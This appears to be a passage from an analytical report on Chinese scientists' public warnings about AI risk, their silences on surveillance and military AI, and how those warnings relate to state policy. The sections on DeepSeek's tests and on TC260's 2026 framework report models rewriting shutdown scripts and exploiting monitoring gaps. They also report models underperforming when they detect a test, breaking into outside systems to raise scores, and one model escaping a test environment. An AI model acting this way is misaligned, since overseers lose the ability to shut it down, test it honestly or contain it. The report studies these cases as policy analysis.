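### Five subjects and their counterexamples

| Subject | Closest counterexample | What the best-known warnings lack |
|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | A 2019 paper by Zeng Yi and colleagues on the risks of facial recognition | Criticism of a particular Chinese programme |
| The Party's use of AI to hold power | Research on AI that manipulates opinion | The Party as the manipulator |
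| Chinese military AI | Zeng's call for human control of all AI-enabled weapons | Any mention of Chinese forces |
| Named Chinese developers | Published test results for models from six Chinese companies | Chinese companies' names |
| A halt inside China | Signatures on calls for a halt everywhere | A request that China stop first or alone |

The last column describes well-known texts. The eight speakers have also lectured in Chinese for many years, so a longer search could turn up exceptions.

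Zeng's 2019 paper covered facial recognition and other biometric identification, such as gait recognition. He and three of the other speakers also supported the superintelligence statement, whose introduction lists the loss of freedom and civil liberties among the concerns about AI. Neither text accuses the Chinese government of anything. Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor, did object to particular state projects, and the authorities suspended her account. Scientists can apparently discuss surveillance as a general problem, but objecting to a named project is much riskier.

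The Party's own use of AI is the topic most nearly absent from the warnings. In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models recommended none and instead praised the government's work. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also praised the government. Zhipu's model also answered a question about Taiwan's democratization by stating that no such process existed. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines on dangerous AI the year before.

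Chinese safety researchers study how AI could manipulate people's beliefs, but the manipulator in their work is a model or a malicious user. Similarly, the essay by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, attributes manipulation to "hostile forces". None of the eight speakers' best-known warnings addresses a government manipulating its own citizens.

Military AI is a less clear case. Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that people must keep effective control of all AI-enabled weapons, which on a plain reading includes China's. Fu Ying's centre has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years. But Zeng's statement was a general principle and the think-tank talks were private, so the public cannot learn from either what the Chinese military is building.

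The critics' weakest example of something the warnings leave out is the names of developers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. Eight of the models came from six Chinese companies: Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. Zhou Bowen, one of the eight speakers, is a co-author. That list doesn't include DeepSeek, but earlier research at Zhou's laboratory singled out two DeepSeek models in a warning that AI might copy itself to other machines without human oversight. Zeng also helped build a set of tests for the most serious risks, which Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

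A technical report reaches far fewer people than a speech, so these scientists may still be more careful in front of an audience. But anyone who reads the report can see which company made each model.

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement both call for a halt that would cover China, and Chinese scientists signed both. Zeng supported a pause, but in his survey about the pause letter only 27.4% backed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On another question, 5.65% favoured pausing all research on large models. Chinese signatories have not publicly proposed that China stop while others continue, and hardly anyone in the West asks that of their own country either.

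### What Western signatories say about their own side

The joint statements can't show which subjects Chinese scientists in particular avoid. When Yao and Yoshua Bengio sign the same text, they share its omissions. Finding a difference requires comparing what the signatories say separately.

On that comparison, Western signatories are bolder. Stuart Russell has campaigned for years for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which the American government opposes. Max Tegmark told Senator Sanders's panel that competition with China was no excuse for leaving American chatbots unregulated. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, has criticised the industry that once employed him, but he left Google first, in 2023, so that he could speak without worrying about the effect on the company. Employment makes people careful in California too, but American universities have no Party committee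 for professors to fear when they criticise the government.

Western executives have also said more about stopping their own work. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes two examples from November 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. The heads of both companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. Neither company gave up on building more powerful AI.

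Part of the difference is that Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and can delay its models, while Yao and Xue have no such models to delay. Amodei's fairest Chinese counterparts are executives, who have said much less.

### Four reasons for saying nothing

Fear is the obvious explanation for a silence, since public criticism of a central policy can end a career.

A lack of interest would look the same to an outside observer. Many people who worry about superintelligence, including some Western researchers, regard surveillance as a separate and smaller problem. A third possibility is that computer scientists leave surveillance to lawyers and weapons to arms-control experts. This may be particularly likely in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose code calls for academicians to stay within their field when they speak in public.

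The fourth is private advice. Xue advises the State Council, and an adviser who attacks a policy in a newspaper may not be asked about it again. He could have raised any of the five subjects privately, and outsiders would not know unless a document leaked or a policy changed.

All four explanations predict the same silence, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that scientists with nothing to fear leave military AI out of 80% of their talks on extinction, and frightened scientists leave it out of every talk. An outsider who thinks a speaker is 50% likely to be frightened, and then hears a talk that doesn't mention military AI, should raise that probability to only about 56%. Hearing more talks by the same person adds little evidence.

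Patterns of omission are more informative. If a scientist criticised American surveillance and weapons but never Chinese ones, lack of interest would no longer explain the silence. Official media do publish criticism of the United States. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in Global Times on 14 September 2026, quoted Chinese experts who said that Washington's anxiety about China was distorting US AI policy. That article shows what the newspaper prints, but the same imbalance would have to appear in Zeng's or Yao's own work to count as evidence about them.

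Division of labour is also easier to believe for some subjects than for others. It explains why a computer scientist would leave facial recognition in the Beijing subway to a law professor, but not why so few law professors followed Lao.

### What students at two universities worry about

Another way to tell fear from lack of interest is to ask people who have less to lose. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Several of the eight speakers teach at these universities. They recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan.

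In one question, students ranked the risks of AI. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, at 26.64%. Existential risk came second, but fell to third, behind misinformation, when the researchers combined the students' full rankings.

The students were much less worried about extinction when asked about it directly. Only 17.32% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. Asked to rank likely causes of human extinction, they put AI whose goals do not match people's last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. US adults also ranked AI last in an earlier American survey, so this attitude isn't unique to China.

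A student can therefore rank existential risk high among the dangers of AI and still think AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Most of the students (80%) thought that AI would do more good than harm, and more of them opposed a six-month worldwide pause (43%) than supported one (35%).

The surveillance result makes it harder to claim that educated Chinese people don't care about the subject. Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so they could not be sure of anonymity, and a nervous student trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to choose surveillance. If fear affected this result, it probably made the figure too low. However, the option did not specify who was watching, and some students may have been thinking of technology companies, which the government itself criticises over privacy.

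The survey shows that concern about surveillance exists close to where the speakers work, but not that the speakers share it. The students chose from options somebody else had written, whereas a scientist giving a speech chooses the subject and how to describe it. A professor who has spent ten years on superintelligence may also have different worries from a 20-year-old. The sample covers two elite universities, and the survey dates from the spring of 2024, before many of the incidents that now alarm researchers.

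Corvino and Li also warn that fear may have affected the more political answers. More than 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, which is what the government would like them to say. But in some polls, large majorities of Americans also want their own government to regulate AI, so the students may have answered honestly.

### Hiding an answer in a list

Political scientists use list experiments to ask such questions without requiring anyone to admit to a sensitive view. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents in both groups report only how many statements they agree with, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two.

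The two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so any difference in their averages comes from the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.45 (invented figures), the difference of 0.65 means that about 65% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers can estimate this share without finding out which people agree.

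In a study published in 2024, three researchers at the University of Southern California used the method in two online surveys in China, in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The researchers also asked the same people directly.

| Statement | Agreement when asked directly (June) | Agreement in the list experiments |
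|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

On average, direct questions overstated support for the Party by more than 25 percentage points. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason, but in the list experiments nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper limits, because some people may have distrusted even the list.

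Other studies have found smaller gaps. A 2018 list experiment put trust in the central government at 77%, compared with 90% when people were asked directly. Another, conducted face to face in 2012 and 2013, found a gap of only four points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey was affiliated with the Party. The amount of concealment is uncertain, though most of the list experiments found a good deal of it.

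These studies give outsiders a reason not to take public agreement with the Party, including a scientist's praise for Xi's formulas, at face value. They do not show that the scientists are secretly critical. In the 2020 list experiments, support for the Party was 10 to 20 points higher among university graduates than among people who had left school early, and Party members were also more supportive than average. None of the studies covered AI, and opinions of the Party are a poor substitute, since a person could approve of the Party while hiding a fear of superintelligence, or dislike it without having any view on AI.

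The method also can't be used on eight people. If respondents' totals typically differ from the average by about 0.9 statements, a list experiment with four scientists in each group would have a margin of error of more than 100 percentage points. The method could work on several hundred Chinese AI researchers at a large conference, with a fourth statement such as "I avoid discussing military AI in public". That would be better evidence of self-censorship than omissions from Zeng's speeches.

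### Companies that test and do not tell

Chinese companies have said less about AI risk than the scientists have, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly finished an internal evaluation of the most serious risks from its models but did not publish the results or say what it had tested. Chang and Hsiao report this in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, citing a South China Morning Post story that relied on unnamed sources. They also cite Sarah Sun, who directs a non-profit on AI governance in Singapore and said that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. In China, a company that calls its own model risky may find it harder to satisfy regulators and investors.

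DeepSeek was secretive about more than catastrophic risk. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on what they disclose, gives the company zero for information about its public datasets in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Outsiders have also had to test DeepSeek's models without its help. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the American non-profit METR lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with "No company involvement", while it tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with their developers.

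By the end of 2026 DeepSeek was much less silent. In October a Chinese safety group published tests in which the company's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek then paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests without external safeguards and in 12% with them. DeepSeek had agreed the fee in advance and could not change or veto the findings.

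Concordia advises caution about the 40%, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was taking a test. It also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself, and that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas tested. Even so, a leading Chinese company had commissioned the tests and allowed the publication of evidence that its model sometimes resists being switched off.

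A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each risk, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest downloadable model. DeepSeek can release them after an ordinary safety assessment.
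- L2 models match or exceed the strongest downloadable model, but not the best models that companies keep on their own servers. They need extra analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- L3 models match or exceed those best models. DeepSeek will let people download them only if its assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

The tiers depend on what competitors have released. If another company released a very dangerous model for download, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1, though it would still have to pass the ordinary assessment. The policy restricts the release of models but does not require DeepSeek to stop training them. When DeepSeek releases a model, it will describe the risks it evaluated, but according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it has not promised to publish its full analysis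 of safety margins for the most capable ones.

### Two executives on risk

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix. Zeng's career disproves this. Huang also has a commercial interest in the matter, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. His claim would have been more accurate if limited to Chinese executives, although two of the best known have said something about risk.

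On 17 September, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, answered a journalist's question about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), he suggested that American companies may see dangers that Chinese developers cannot, because American models are more advanced. He thought Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development against safety. Huawei itself published the exchange in October, so it evidently did not want to hide his remarks.

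Xu accepted that the American fears might be real but came to almost the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. His reasoning suits Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, which gains when Chinese developers speed up. It is also a poor argument, because people don't need to experience a danger to prepare for it, and the DeepSeek tests found some of the behaviour that worries Americans in a Chinese model that was behind the best American ones.

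Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a company paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This falls far short of predicting extinction, and engineers might say the same about any unreliable software. As the founder in control of the company, Liang presumably approved its published risk policy, and that approval is better evidence of his views than one word in a paper.

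### Sincere and incomplete

Speakers can sincerely believe a warning that leaves out much of what they know. Zeng could be terrified of superintelligence and uneasy about surveillance, but willing to discuss only superintelligence in People's Daily. He could also be terrified of superintelligence and have no strong opinion about surveillance.

Whether an omission matters depends on how the audience uses the warning. Leaving out surveillance doesn't weaken the evidence that models deceive their testers, which researchers can check for themselves. The omission matters more when the scientists propose remedies. Most of the eight speakers want governments to supervise AI more closely, which makes sense if the main danger is a machine that nobody can switch off. But a government could also use AI to make itself impossible to remove, and the power to shut down a runaway machine would not prevent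 that. The China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian regimes to control information among the catastrophic risks.

Western proposals for government control of AI have the same difficulty, but Western scientists can publicly ask who will restrain the government. A Chinese scientist who asked that about the Party would take a serious personal risk. Foreign officials can therefore give the Chinese warnings full weight as descriptions of what AI systems might do, but they can't tell from the scientists' silence about restraining the Party whether the scientists trust it with that much control.

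## Who moved first, the scientists or the state

A scientist who voiced a fear years before officials did was probably not passing on their message. Outsiders can use public documents to check who spoke first, without guessing at anyone's motives. Most of the dates below come from Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Singer and colleagues, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

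| Date | Scientists and other experts | Party and government |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun writes about a machine "superbrain" | |
| 2017 | | The State Council's AI plan asks for safe and controlled AI |
| 2018 | Gao Wen lectures the Politburo on AI | The Politburo holds its first study session on AI |
| 2019 | Fu Ying leads work on principles that include controllable AI | |
| 2021, June | Huang, Gao and five others publish on the dangers of artificial general intelligence | |
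| 2021, September | Xue Lan chairs the committee that writes the ministry's norms | The science ministry's norms say AI must always be under human control |
| 2023 | Scientists sign the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first IDAIS statement | In October, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the demand for human control |
| 2024, March | IDAIS proposes red lines in Beijing | |
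| 2024, July | | The Third Plenum asks for an AI safety supervision system |
| 2024, September | | The first AI Safety Governance Framework describes AI competing with humans for control |
| 2025, February | CnAISDA makes its debut in Paris | |
| 2025, April | | Xi holds a Politburo session on AI, and the official summary warns of "unprecedented risks" |
| 2025, September | | The second framework adds a principle on preventing loss of control |
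| 2026, July | | Xi tells the Shanghai conference that AI must always stay under human control |
| 2026, September | | The third framework reports models that resist shutdown |

### The earliest warnings

Huang's article appeared six years before the ministry's norms, so no official could have asked him to promote them. According to Logogram, he expected recursive self-improvement to help push machines past human intelligence, a possibility that the standards committee TC260 warned about eleven years later. But Huang was mostly hopeful in 2015, and thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people. The article is good evidence that he became interested in superintelligence independently, but weaker evidence that he feared it.

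Other researchers on state salaries were gloomier. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote an essay on the risks of superintelligence, and in the late 2010s Ding devoted all of *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to translating it. In August 2020 Wang Yanyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, argued that existing governance would largely fail to contain the risks of future AI. Wang expected ethical rules and corporate self-regulation to break down, and complained that no area of innovation was off limits.

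*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is easy to count twice, because Sheehan presents it as Gao Wen's work and Logogram presents it as Huang's. Both men were among its seven authors. The team traced the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness". They wanted developers to assess a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, and to strictly limit its basic values. They also called for technical standards and more international cooperation.

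This was a few months before the ministry's norms, but the scientists were not clearly first, because the paper came from a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy that advises the government. The project's subject was the security and "independent controllability" (自主可控) of AI. "Independent controllability" usually means that China can make a technology without relying on foreigners. The academy had asked for advice on this broad subject, but the authors seem to have chosen to focus on machines that escape human control, and the state probably didn't request that conclusion.

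### Official texts that came early

Fu points out in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the State Council's 2017 plan already emphasised safe and controlled AI. If the planners were thinking of AI escaping human control, the state raised that concern before nearly every scientist in the table. Sheehan doubts that they were, because although senior leaders had used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, the context suggested that they meant national security and China's own control over the technology.

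The 2021 norms are harder to dismiss as evidence that the state moved first, because their phrase "always under human control" is close to what worried scientists say. Sheehan calls the norms the first hint that fears about the most advanced AI had entered policy discussions. They came before the pause letter and Zeng Yi's speech to the Security Council, so a sceptic can fairly say that the scientists who spoke up in 2023 were following an official text. But an expert committee led by a Tsinghua professor wrote the norms for a single ministry, and they were not binding.

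The test therefore gives different results for different people. Huang passes it easily. Andrew Yao began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020, before the norms, but he spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. Zhang Bo's remark that people had "already lost control" came a year after the norms. We can learn almost nothing from the dates in Zhou Bowen's case, because he says he has been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016 but made his public debut as head of the Shanghai laboratory in July 2024, the month of the Third Plenum.

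### From private talk to the Third Plenum

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan said in September 2024 that two years earlier, people in China had sometimes talked about AI safety in private, but it had been largely missing from mainstream policy debate and not well represented in technical debate. The government mostly treated AI as a problem of managing public opinion and left it to the Cyberspace Administration. Before ChatGPT, only the science ministry had referred explicitly to the loss of human control.

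ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on the safety of advanced AI with well-known Chinese and Western scientists, and over that year many of China's leading computer scientists said publicly that they shared the international concern. Then, in October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative gave the top leadership's backing to the demand for human control that the ministry had made two years earlier.

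Sheehan regards the Third Plenum document as the first at such a senior level to refer to AI safety in the sense of public safety. He bases this on the placement of the sentence about AI, which follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage that also covers disaster relief. The document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. A line about AI in a list of public emergencies is unlikely to be about censorship, which partly answers the China Media Project. It disputes that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, and names Sheehan among those who think they are. It cites the Cyberspace Administration's content standards, which do put political security first.

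Sheehan thinks it plausible that the scientists persuaded the leaders, because academics in China sit on government advisory bodies and have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts. But he told Colville that outsiders have only circumstantial evidence that Yao's message got through. The scientists would still have spoken first if ChatGPT had alarmed them and officials separately, because a professor can react to a new technology in the next lecture, while a Party document takes months to draft and clear.

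Another explanation gives scientists a smaller role. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China sees its own technology and economy. Xi's warning of April 2025 could fit this pattern. Three months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that made China look competitive with America, and a more confident leadership might have felt able to talk about risk. The plenum fits less well, because it came half a year before DeepSeek's success.

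### How an expert's idea gets into an official text

Some experts speak to the leadership directly, as Gao Wen did at the Politburo's 2018 session, and professors from Peking and Tsinghua universities have advised on AI regulations. But for loss of control, the channel most visible to outsiders is TC260, which has published a new AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

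The acknowledgments of the second framework include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The frameworks are not binding, but they lead to standards that can be. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it publicly invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. An expert who wants a Chinese standard to cover runaway AI can therefore volunteer to help draft it.

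The framework became more concrete about loss of control each year. In 2024 its drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. China Daily (2024) linked that version to Xi's global initiative. In 2025 the drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, described in more detail how AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the new principle on loss of control was about threats to human survival.

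TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported cases of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately performing worse when they detected a test, and breaking into outside systems to improve their scores. It also proposes work on common rules for catastrophic AI risks. In May, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies had issued separate guidelines stating that users should keep the final decision over what an AI agent does.

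Much of this resembles the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 and presented to Chinese officials. Two of those red lines, self-copying and power-seeking, appeared in the first framework six months later, and the three frameworks together cover them all. No other official text follows the scientists' demands so closely. However, these ideas were already common in Western research, so the drafters could have found them there. The scientists also wanted to ban systems that cross these lines, whereas TC260 treats such systems as risks to manage and calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

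Wording has also passed the other way, from Xi to TC260. In July 2026, according to China News Service, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Two months later TC260 copied that sentence word for word into its new framework. But the heading above it, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (防范失控), was already in the 2025 framework. That framework came out ten months before Xi told the Shanghai conference that measures for 防范失控 must keep up with the technology. Xi or his speechwriters may have taken the phrase from the experts, or he and the experts may both have used a phrase that officials were already using.

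Officials still have a lot of influence over the text. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two drafting bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre, and mentions the other research institutes and companies only in general terms. Both experts and officials have probably worked on any sentence about losing control of AI in such a document, and a reader can't tell who suggested it.

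The frameworks appear to be written mainly for Chinese regulators and developers rather than foreigners. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released the 2025 framework at China's national cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. TC260 released the 2026 framework at the same domestic event. All three documents are still useful to Chinese diplomats, and the 2025 and 2026 ones come with English translations.

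### How the experts got their institute

CnAISDA is the best-documented case of experts getting something they wanted, and the idea for it came from abroad. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China. For the next seven months there was no public sign that China wanted its own institute.

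In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when remarks by Max Tegmark raised the possibility of a Chinese AI safety institute. The Third Plenum in July did not mention an institute, but some people took its line on AI safety as a sign that the leadership might prioritise the safety of advanced AI. A report published that month, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good. The argument was convenient because a country that provides a public good gains prestige as well as safety. The rival bids to become China's institute came over the following months.

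Like Canada, France and India, China built its institute, CnAISDA, as a network of existing organisations. This settled the rivalry because the government did not have to choose a winner. Xue's institute co-hosted the launch in Paris in February 2025. By July CnAISDA was running a main session of the Shanghai AI conference, where Shanghai's executive vice mayor and the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission spoke, according to the technology site IT Home. At the same session, member institutions published revised safety commitments for companies, with new sections on international cooperation and on the risks of the most advanced AI.

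In this case the experts asked before the state acted in public, which supports the policy-entrepreneur reading. Singer and colleagues also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi's Politburo session of April 2025. That is possible, but the session came only two months after the Paris launch, and officials may have begun preparing it before then. The history also relies on interviews, and any entrepreneurs among the interviewees would have had a reason to remember their own part as decisive.

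The experts did not get a model-testing institute like Britain's. The government supported the part of the plan that gave it a seat at international meetings and left out the part that could have slowed Chinese companies down. Officials persuaded of the danger would presumably have wanted the testing too, although they may have been content to leave that to CnAISDA's members.

### The comparison with climate change

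*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares AI risk to climate change, another danger that Chinese officials once regarded as a foreign concern. ("Climate-pilled" is slang for convinced about climate change.) In the 1980s and 1990s, demand for electricity in China often exceeded supply by 10% to 20% at peak times, and the government feared that limits on emissions would hold back growth. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding emissions cuts. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West.

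Chan places the change in the mid-to-late 2000s. In 2006, after a four-year study of how climate change would affect China, twelve government agencies reported that it was already threatening food supplies and fragile ecosystems. The five-year plan that began in 2011 made clean technology a central goal. Chan concludes that Chinese officials will take AI risk seriously when they see it as a threat to China, even if they don't believe superintelligence is close.

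The comparison fits the diplomacy well. When the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, it sounded much like the people who had complained of a low-carbon conspiracy. Chan also quotes President Hu Jintao, who said in 2007 that developed countries should cut emissions first. The government's own study had described the damage to China a year earlier. Beijing could evidently acknowledge a danger at home and still refuse to let foreigners set the terms, so its rejection of the American calls doesn't show that officials disbelieve their own scientists.

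The comparison holds less well for how officials became convinced. The 2006 study could cite worsening droughts in China, but no runaway AI has yet done serious damage there. The nearest thing to a home-grown warning came in August 2026, when a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got past the restrictions of a British test environment. No group of twelve agencies is known to have studied what losing control of AI would do to China. The frameworks come closest, but one regulator's standards committee produced them.

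Chan cites China's effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and not only from imported oil and gas, as evidence that it is sincere about the climate. China has not made a comparable sacrifice for AI safety. Clean technology also gave it electric cars and solar panels to sell, so it could profit from acting on its convictions. A rule that delays the release of a powerful model would cost Chinese developers money and bring no comparable new industry.

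Chan adds that public climate denial in China stopped after 2011, perhaps because censors removed it. If they did, anyone who counted Chinese climate statements after that year would have found near-unanimous concern but learned little about what individual scientists thought.

### When the test stops working

AI risk may be reaching the same stage. The timing test only works for a period when scientists were saying something that officials were not. For the general claim that people could lose control of AI, that period was over by September 2024, when the first framework described the risk in some detail. A Chinese scientist who makes the claim today could be sincere, trying to advance a career or acting on a request, and the date of the speech won't help anyone tell which.

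Zeng repeated his extinction warning in Beijing on 4 July 2026, thirteen days before Xi spoke in Shanghai. The close timing is weak evidence that Zeng was preparing the audience on the state's behalf, because he had been giving the same warning for three years and the forum's organisers, not Xi's office, presumably set the date.

Sincere scientists also have good reasons to speak when officials do. A scientist who wants to change policy and has waited years for the leadership to mention AI safety has a strong reason to publish soon after it does. Journalists call professors that week, editors want articles on the subject, and a warning that quotes Xi is safer than one that doesn't. A burst of warnings after a speech by Xi should therefore be expected whether or not anybody ordered them.

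Timing can still be useful evidence for claims that go beyond the official position. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. In October 2025, Zeng and Yao signed in support of a prohibition on superintelligence, which no Chinese official has publicly endorsed. If Beijing adopts something similar in a few years, those signatures will show that the scientists moved first. The scientists and the state are closer on the risk to human survival. An article in the Party journal Qiushi on 16 November 2026 described human survival as endangered, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

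A change of official line in the other direction would reveal more. If the leadership decided that talk of losing control of AI was holding back the economy and dropped it from speeches and standards, scientists who kept warning about it would be hard to describe as messengers for the state. If they all stopped within weeks, outsiders would have to work out whether they had been following instructions all along or had become afraid to speak.
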